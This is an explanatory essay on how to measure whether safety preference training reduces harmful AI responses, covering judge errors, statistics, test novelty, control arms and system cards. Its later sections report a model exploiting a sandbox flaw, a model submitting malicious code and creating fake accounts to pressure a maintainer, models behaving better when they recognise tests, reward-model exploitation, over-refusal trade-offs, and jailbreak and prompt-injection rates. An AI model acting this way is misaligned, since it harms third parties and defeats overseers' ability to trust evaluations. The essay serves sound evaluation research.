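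The correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the model being tested. Suppose training cuts a model's true harm rate from 10% to 5% but also makes it apologise before complying, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 94% to 50%. If the false-positive rate stays at 2%, the measured rate is 4.4%. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 2.6%, about half the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' results with the same set of judge error rates can reverse the comparison between them. In a test on knowledge questions, the corrected results confidently favoured the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model separately. For preference training, this means having people label responses from the model both before and after training.

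The equation also helps explain MART's results. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured fall equals the true fall multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the measured fall in percentage points cannot exceed the true one. The reward model measured a fall of 26.6 points, and the human raters measured 9.2. If the human raters were right, the reward model's error rates must have changed between the two models it judged. If the raters missed much of the harm in both models, the true fall could have been larger than 9.2 points.

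### Rare events and paired tests

The measured harm rate has sampling error even when the judge is perfect, and the usual formula for that error works badly when harmful responses are rare. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval of *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed harm rate and *n* is the number of prompts. If 2 of 200 responses are harmful, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, although a harm rate cannot be negative. If none are harmful, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true harm rate is known to be exactly zero.

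Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 2 harmful responses out of 200, this gives 0.3% to 3.6%. SafeDPO's result of 0 out of 200 gives 0% to 1.9%. When there are no harmful responses, a quick alternative is to divide 3 by the number of prompts, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% here. By this rule, a developer would need 3,000 prompts with no harmful responses to show that the true rate is below 0.1%.

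These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Many safety tests include several versions of the same request, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. A test with 1,000 prompts built from 100 requests can therefore be much less informative than a test with 1,000 independent prompts.

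A comparison of two versions of a model is more precise when both get the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, and a paired test removes much of this variation by comparing the two responses to each prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the outcomes differ. If training had no effect, a change from harmful to safe would be as likely as the reverse.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 30 of 500 prompts before training and 18 afterwards, with 12 prompts producing harm both times. Then the response changed from harmful to safe on 18 prompts and from safe to harmful on 6. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time, which is the chance of getting 6 or fewer heads, or 18 or more, in 24 coin tosses. A test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 8%, and a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would miss the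 improvement. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 prompts have different outcomes and an approximation when there are more.

Developers need each prompt's result to run a paired test, but many papers publish only the overall rates. Even a statistically significant result may reflect a change in the judge's errors. If the model has learned to phrase harmful answers in a way the judge misses, a larger paired test will only make the false improvement look more certain.

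## Whether the reduction holds on new prompts

A harm rate can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the test prompts may resemble the training prompts. A model that has learned to decline a few thousand requests will probably decline close variants of them too, so a low harm rate on those variants is little evidence of how it will respond to requests its developers did not anticipate.

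### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose the training prompts include the request to copy a doctor's signature. A tester could then choose from four kinds of prompt, each newer to the model than the last:

| Test prompts | Example | What a low harm rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unused prompts from the same collection | A request to copy a landlord's signature, from the same crowdworkers | The model has not simply memorised its training prompts |
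| Prompts from another collection | A forgery request that other people wrote for another project | The improvement does not depend on one group's wording and choice of topics |
| New kinds of harm or new languages | A request for help with stalking, when training covered only fraud and violence, or a forgery request in Swahili | The model has learned something broader than a list of topics or English phrases |
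| Attacks written against the finished model | A tester sees the model refuse, changes approach and tries again | The model withstands people who are looking for its remaining weaknesses |

The order is only approximate. A model may handle an unfamiliar kind of harm when the request is plain, yet fail when an attacker disguises a familiar one. A low harm rate under attack applies only to the attackers who took part, since others with more time or skill might succeed.

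The same test can be newer to one model than to another. MART's target model had trained on variations of prompts written for MART, so Anthropic's harmlessness test set came from a different collection than its training prompts. For Llama 2, the test set was closer to unused prompts from the same collection, because Meta had trained Llama 2's safety reward model partly on Anthropic's harmlessness data. MART used that reward model to choose its training responses, so Anthropic's data also influenced MART's target model indirectly.

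### How familiar prompts get into a test

A random split can put similar prompts in both the training and test data, even if no identical prompt appears in both. If every prompt has one close variant and a developer sets aside a random tenth of the collection for testing, about 90% of the test prompts will have their variant in the training data. When prompts have many variants, a test prompt will almost certainly have at least one in the training data. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, reused one template to ask for many different insults. Developers can avoid this overlap by putting all prompts from the same template on the same side of the split.

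Collections with different names can also share prompts. For the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues took prompts from public collections, including Anthropic's red-teaming data. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote questions from the same data as instructions for their own safety examples. Anthropic's red-teaming prompts would therefore not be an entirely new test for models trained on either dataset.

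Retesting a model on attacks that succeeded before can make its harm rate seem to fall even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model responds harmfully to each of 1,000 prompts 20% of the time. A tester tries each prompt once and keeps the roughly 200 that succeed. If the tester tries those 200 again on the same model, only about 40 will succeed, and the harm rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 20%. Comparing two models on successful attacks is fair only if the tester found the attacks without using either model's results.

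Developers can also make a test less informative by using it repeatedly. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, all with a true harm rate of 5%, and test each on a separate random sample of 200 prompts. On average, the best-scoring version will have a measured rate of about 2.4%. Anthropic guarded against this in a 2026 project where AI agents developed training methods for ten alignment failures. The agents repeatedly tried to improve scores on safety benchmarks, and the researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used. The methods still reduced the failures significantly, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

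### Where Safe RLHF, MART and Llama 2 stand

The prompts in Safe RLHF's test set were not all equally new to the model. Dai and colleagues say they kept the public prompts out of training, but they do not say this about the 10% of red-teaming prompts they also included. Red teaming began only in the second round, so they cannot have fixed the whole test set before training started.

The red-teaming prompts are unlikely to explain most of the fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. Suppose they made up a fifth of the test, and that Alpaca-7B responded harmfully to all of them and Beaver-v3 to none. The rate on the other prompts would still have fallen from 41% to 3%. But the researchers published only an overall rate for each model, so it is unclear how much less the model improved on the least familiar prompts.

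Ge and colleagues tested MART on their own prompts and on Anthropic's. They split their own prompts so that the test set included every combination of harm category and attack style. This made the test broad, but few kinds of request in it were new to the model. According to the reward model, harm fell by 85% on these prompts and by 74% on Anthropic's. Human raters found a larger fall on Anthropic's prompts, 60% compared with 53%.

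If people rated every response, the difference between 53% and 60% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the reward model's figures probably could not. One possible explanation is that the target model learned to exploit the reward model's errors, most effectively on prompts like those it trained on. The human ratings suggest that the real improvement was about as large on Anthropic's prompts as on MART's own.

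Attacks written for the latest version of the target model succeeded more often than the prompts in MART's fixed test set, and still did so about twice as often in the fourth round. These attacks came from an attacker that the target had trained against in earlier rounds, so an unfamiliar attacker might have succeeded more often.

Ge and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 70B Chat may have done so well on Anthropic's prompts because it had trained on Anthropic's data. If so, it should have a larger advantage on Anthropic's prompts than on MART's, compared with other models. The table gives each model's harm rate on Anthropic's prompts as a percentage of its rate on MART's:

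| Model | Reward model as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 76% | 35% |

The reward model's figures fit the suggestion, but the human ratings show no special advantage for Llama 2. Familiarity could still have had an effect, because Anthropic's data is public and OpenAI may have trained on it too.

### Reworded requests and longer conversations

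A model can learn to recognise the form of an attack without learning what makes the request harmful. For instance, Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples gave less protection against harmful instructions when the examples were phrased as questions. Similarly, Ge and colleagues say GCG's character strings became less effective so quickly because they were ungrammatical and always came at the end of a request, which made them easy to spot.

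Developers can make such cues less useful by also including them in acceptable requests. ReSI, the automated loop that chooses its own training method, has two options that do this. One trains the model to imitate suitable answers to harmful requests and to acceptable requests that look similar. The other uses reinforcement learning to reward safe responses to harmful requests, but rewards responses to acceptable requests only if they are safe and comply fully. A model that refused every request with a suspicious form would earn no reward on the acceptable ones.

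The three tests that Zheng and colleagues used for ReSI differ in novelty. WildJailbreak's test prompts come from the same collection as the training requests, HarmBench is another collection, and X-Teaming is an unfamiliar attack that takes several turns. The harm rates given earlier correspond to these proportional reductions:

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
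| Qwen3.6-27B | 96% | 100% | 79% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 97% | 94% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 94% | 62% |
| Safin-1 | 83% | 0% | 33% |

For the first three models, almost all of the improvement carried over to HarmBench, and most of it to X-Teaming. Safin-1 had little room to improve on HarmBench, where its harm rate was already 0.25%.

The smaller reductions on X-Teaming do not necessarily mean the models learned less about resisting it, because an attack with several turns has several chances to succeed. For example, if each of seven attempts independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 79% of the time. Cutting the chance per attempt by 90%, to 2%, lowers the overall rate to 13%, a reduction of only 83%.

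X-Teaming also works against models from leading developers. Zheng and colleagues tested it on several, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and report success rates from 56.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 84.9% for the most vulnerable model. The rates for their own four models after ReSI training ranged from 17.0% to 43.4%. These results show that safety training can transfer to an unfamiliar attack, but they don't show how well preference pairs alone would do, because ReSI combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

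### From one subject to another

Testing whether the reduction extends to a new kind of harm requires leaving that kind out of training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues left out subjects such as health in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model being trained for meeting them. This method is related to training on preference pairs, but the reward comes from grading single responses.

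The conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on the standard mixture. The model trained on the traits did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

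Two more models provide stronger evidence of transfer. When the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the special 5%, one model still improved on tests about health and mental health. When they used only health conversations, the other improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and became significantly worse on one. For example, on programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On a broader test of misalignment, its score rose from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could have been due to chance.

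Another comparison shows that the reward mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Greater caution explains only part of the difference. The model trained on the traits refused more often, but it also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts both models had answered.

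It is less clear how new the 53 tests were. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating in code and a conversation about a doubtful medical claim may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since training a few broad tendencies would be useful because many tests depend on them. This overlap also means the results may not extend to harms that depend on something else, such as recognising that a chemistry question is dangerous. The two experiments that left out subjects did not test languages missing from the training data.

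A model's rank on one existing alignment test is also weak evidence of its rank on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of these tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

The gains were smaller on prompts from real use. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 tests that used data from OpenAI's deployed products, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The comparison is rough because the tests measure different behaviours, and models sometimes recognise artificial tests, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who relied on benchmarks alone might overestimate the improvement in ordinary use.

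*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent replication, had mixed results. It used openly available models and training tasks because OpenAI had not released the details of its own. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to steer with prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona.

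Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial training conversations may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room to improve. OpenAI's earlier training may also have made GPT-OSS-20B especially responsive to this method. Three models are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but the replication shows that broad transfer is possible outside OpenAI, though not guaranteed.

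Other kinds of alignment training transfer less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final training as an assistant. Researchers trained models on documents describing either aligned or misaligned AI. The choice of documents affected behaviour on tests close to the training data, but not on less similar ones. In ordinary chat, models trained on either set of documents were somewhat more aligned than models without the extra training. In tests where models acted as agents, neither set had a noticeable effect.

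The misaligned documents improved the chat result about as much as the aligned documents did, so something about the extra training other than the aligned documents' message must have been responsible. Without this control arm, OpenAI's result would have looked like evidence that the message had worked.

### A design that supports a causal claim

A developer can check whether the reduction extends beyond prompts like those in training by fixing a test set before the first round. Each template and each source should go entirely into either training or testing. Some tests should also cover a category of harm that was left out of training. Dai and colleagues labelled 14 categories, for example, so a developer could train on 13 and test on the other.

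The developer then removes near-duplicates. Matching sequences of words finds copied text, and comparing numerical representations of meaning can find paraphrases. The search must cover every stage of training, including the reward model's data and any earlier safety training. When later rounds add new prompts, the developer should check them against the frozen test and delete any matches from the training data, because deleting them from the test would change what it measures from one round to the next.

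The control arm starts from the same model and trains on the same number of preference pairs for the same number of updates, but its pairs are unrelated to safety; they might compare summaries or explanations of school mathematics. The choice of pairs matters because some can make a model more harmful. Kim and colleagues' helpfulness labels rewarded harmful answers to risky prompts, so a control arm trained on them would make the safety pairs look more effective than they were. Reporting the starting model's harm rate as well would reveal this problem.

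A control arm with unrelated pairs measures the combined effect of the safety prompts, responses and labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the developer would need another arm with the same prompts and responses but different labels. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly kept the conversations and changed the reward.

Every arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, because results can vary widely between runs. Kumar and colleagues found that one model's harm rate varied by about 10 points between seeds. Jagadeesh and colleagues' error bars cover the variation between sampled responses, but not between training runs.

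After training ends, people who have not seen the training prompts write a new set. These prompts cannot have leaked into the training data because they did not exist yet. The writers should not try them on the trained model first, or they may keep the ones that happen to succeed.

A separate group then attacks the finished models. The attackers should spend equal time on the safety-trained model and the control arm, without knowing which is which. Attacks developed only against the safety-trained model would fit its particular weaknesses, so reusing them on the control arm would make the comparison unfair.

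### What the control arm reveals

Suppose a developer follows this design and gets the following harm rates:

| Test prompts | Starting model | Control arm | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts, similar to those used in training | 30% | 26% | 5% |
| Fresh prompts, written after training | 30% | 26% | 12% |

Testing only the safety-trained model on familiar prompts would show a fall of 25 points, but only 14 of those points carry over to new prompts. The control arm fell by 4 points without any safety pairs, so 4 of the 25 come from further training in general. The safety pairs explain the other 21 points on familiar prompts (26 − 5), compared with 14 on new ones (26 − 12), and the 7-point difference reflects familiarity with the prompts.

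The developer needs the control arm's results on both sets of prompts, because the fresh prompts might be harder. If the control arm had responded harmfully to 33% of the fresh prompts, the safety pairs would account for a 21-point reduction on both sets (33 − 12 on the fresh one). The safety-trained model's higher harm rate on fresh prompts would then reflect their difficulty, with no sign that familiarity had helped.

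These estimates would be uncertain even if the judge made no mistakes. With 500 prompts in each set, and assuming every result is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point effect is about 9 to 19 points. The interval for the 7-point familiarity effect is wider, about 1 to 13 points, because that estimate combines the errors from four harm rates. A developer could be fairly confident that training had helped on fresh prompts, but would know little about the size of the familiarity effect. With 2,000 prompts in each set, both intervals would be half as wide.

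Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty. If each arm's harm rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, comparing one run of each arm adds a standard error of 4.2 points. The 500 prompts contribute only 2.4 points to the standard error of the 14-point effect, so in this case repeating the training would help more than enlarging the test. Three runs of each arm would reduce the contribution from seeds to about 2.4 points.

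The developer also has to test all the models on acceptable requests, including new ones that resemble the harmful test prompts. Suppose the control arm declines 3% of these and the safety-trained model declines 15%. The 14-point reduction in harm would still be real, but some of it might come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. If both declined 3%, the developer would have much stronger evidence that the safety pairs had taught the model to tell harmful requests from acceptable ones.

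## What reports on deployed models show

Developers rarely publish controlled comparisons for the models they release. Their system cards, which describe a new model's training, test results and risks, usually compare the model with a predecessor that differs in many ways besides safety training. OpenAI ran a more informative comparison in 2025, when it changed how its models learn to handle risky requests.

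### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer a request in full or refuse it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of how this could fail. Two prompts asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same details of a circuit that ignites a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more sinister. It had learned in training to react to the user's apparent intent, so its decision depended more on the wording of the request than on the danger of the answer.

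Safe-completion training judges the response instead. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores each response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and

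reward = helpfulness × safety.

A severe violation of OpenAI's written rules has a safety score of 0, and a minor one has a score in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a lawful alternative. In the example of the doctor's signature, the scores might be:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief suggestion to practise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
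| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on an appeal | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. The one-line refusal also gets a low combined score, which discourages the stock refusals that Anthropic's early models gave. But a mildly unsafe response can score higher than a bare refusal, as the suggestion to practise does here.

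### Two comparisons with refusal training

To test safe-completions, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with refusal training. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. OpenAI also compared two released models, o3, which used refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions, though these differed in much else. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. A reasoning model judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

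In the controlled pair, safe-completions made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly malicious prompts, safety was about the same, while helpfulness rose by more than a point. Unsafe responses to malicious requests about illicit acts increased slightly, though OpenAI thinks these responses were probably less severe. The increase may have occurred partly because the reward was higher for mild violations than for bare refusals.

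GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled pair of models showed no similar gain on malicious prompts, much of the 10-point improvement may have come from other differences between the released models. OpenAI interprets the result as stronger models learning the method better, which would also fit.

People then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe:

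| | Unsafe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 13% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 10% | 53% |
| Released models: o3 | 15% | 32% |
| Released models: GPT-5 Thinking | 10% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the automated judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

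The controlled experiment is strong evidence that safe-completion training makes a model more helpful than refusal training does, at a similar level of safety. It does not measure how much harm either method prevents, because both models had safety training. OpenAI also relaxed its rules on wrongdoing and now allows, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves work. Harm rates judged under the old and new rules are therefore not comparable. The human reviewers did not see the rules, so their verdicts are a useful check.

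### Rates in the latest system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains how the company now tests for harm. Its main test consists of difficult conversations from real use, chosen because existing models handled them badly, so error rates are higher than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI runs the test with its external safeguards off and gives the same prompts to earlier models. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its rules, judges and prompts change.

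Testing with prompts that defeated earlier models favours the new one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat past GPT models, so those models are expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Those prompts test whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, but they do not remove the older models' disadvantage.

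Other cards compare successive models in similar ways:

| New model | Compared with | Harmful requests | Acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | As safe or safer on all main tests | Fewer unnecessary refusals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests | Rarely refused |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably | Refused more often |
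| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Safety score changed by 0.10 percentage points | Unjustified refusals stayed low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 attributes the slight decline mainly to requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall rate would hide these opposite changes. The figures for Sonnet 5, which come from Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in its programming tool, Claude Code, show the familiar trade-off between harm and over-refusal.

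Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses automated judges for these results and reports changes instead of absolute rates. A change of 0.10 points would be large if the previous harm rate was 0.2% but trivial if it was 10%.

Newer models do not always do better. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards independently, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found the two new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the boundary of what they refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly fixed the problem.

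### Changes that arrive together

OpenAI attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes throughout training, from the initial training text to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also added new training against jailbreaks. The card compares only finished models, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

How a deployed model handles harmful requests also depends on the system around it. Anthropic tested the same Claude Opus 5 model on the claude.ai website and through its developer interface without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation). The model handled harmful requests better on the website, where the system prompt includes safety guidance. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk.

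Filters can have an even larger effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that earlier version's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A company can therefore greatly change how often users are blocked without any new preference training.

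Filters can also hide a failure in the model's own training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by an outside group that studies biological risks. One test used requests for help with evading screening. An early variant rarely refused when OpenAI's biological filters were off, but every variant refused every time with full safeguards on. Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed the problem.

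SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later, it received an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. The variants shared the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but had different safeguards, so the improvement cannot simply be credited to another round of preference training.

Ganguli and colleagues separated some of these influences in their 2022 red-teaming study. They compared four types of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

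- a plain language model;
- the same model with a written prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- the prompted model with rejection sampling, in which a reward model for harmlessness picked the safest of 16 responses;
- a model trained with RLHF to raise that reward model's score.

Crowdworkers attacked the models and rated their own success. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Prompting alone gave no significant protection. Rejection sampling gave the most protection at every size, although those models often avoided harm by giving evasive answers.

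The study suggests that preference labels can reduce harm either by changing the model or by selecting among its responses. It is observational because workers adapted their attacks to each model's replies, so the models did not face the same prompts. The RLHF result is still informative because, at 52 billion parameters, the trained model was much harder to attack than the prompted one. However, the result is old and comes from models far weaker than current ones.

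### From chat to actions

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code, browsing websites or sending email. Any of its steps may cause harm, even if its final message looks harmless. OpenAI therefore judges both Astra's actions and its final responses in agent tests, and reports that Astra avoids harmful actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing a model only in chat can miss harmful behavior that appears when it works as an agent. In single-turn chat, Claude Opus 5.5's harmless response rate was only slightly lower than Opus 5's. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent in Claude Code and computer-use settings, without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, but it also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate.

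Agents also face prompt injection, in which a website or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 98% at the old rate and 19% at the new one.

An agent can also cause harm that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

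The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

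The institute then replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate. When researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A chat test containing only that question would therefore often have missed the behavior seen in the scenario.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did may arise because preference pairs usually compare written replies. Anthropic's early pairs, Meta's pairs and the Safe RLHF pairs all did, so they gave models no direct practice at stopping partway through a task. The investigation established that the gap exists but not what caused it, because it did not vary the preference data and Mythos 5's training included much more than such pairs.

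### When a model recognises the test

In the same investigation, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they think they are being tested.

Suppose two models each attack in 40% of runs when they believe the situation is real and in 10% when they believe it is a test. If the older model recognises the test in 20% of runs, its measured attack rate is 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). If the newer one recognises it in 70% of runs, its rate is 19%. The measured rate falls by almost half, although the newer model is no safer outside a test.

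The bias could also run the other way. A model might attack more often when it takes a scenario for a simulation, since no real person would be hurt. In that case, more frequent recognition would raise the newer models' measured attack rate, and the drop from older models would understate the improvement.

Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test does not fully solve the problem. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as being more realistic. Researchers can learn more by varying how realistic the scenario is and measuring how the attack rate changes, but they still need evidence that the model did not recognise the realistic version as a test.

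OpenAI's models raise the same difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. OpenAI measures a related behaviour, reasoning about how a response will be graded or monitored, only in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model was better at controlling that text than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention grading or monitoring is weak evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

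### What outside evaluators conclude

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that external groups tested the model before release and that it achieved the best score yet on Anthropic's own automated audit of behaviour. One of those groups was METR, an independent AI evaluator, which examined whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR (2026) states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR's evaluation therefore does not independently confirm the audit score.

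In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. One limitation the report lists for this argument is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

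Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in the newest Claude models remains low. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's system card but did not test the models, so this judgement depends on the same kind of evidence that METR found inadequate for an earlier generation.
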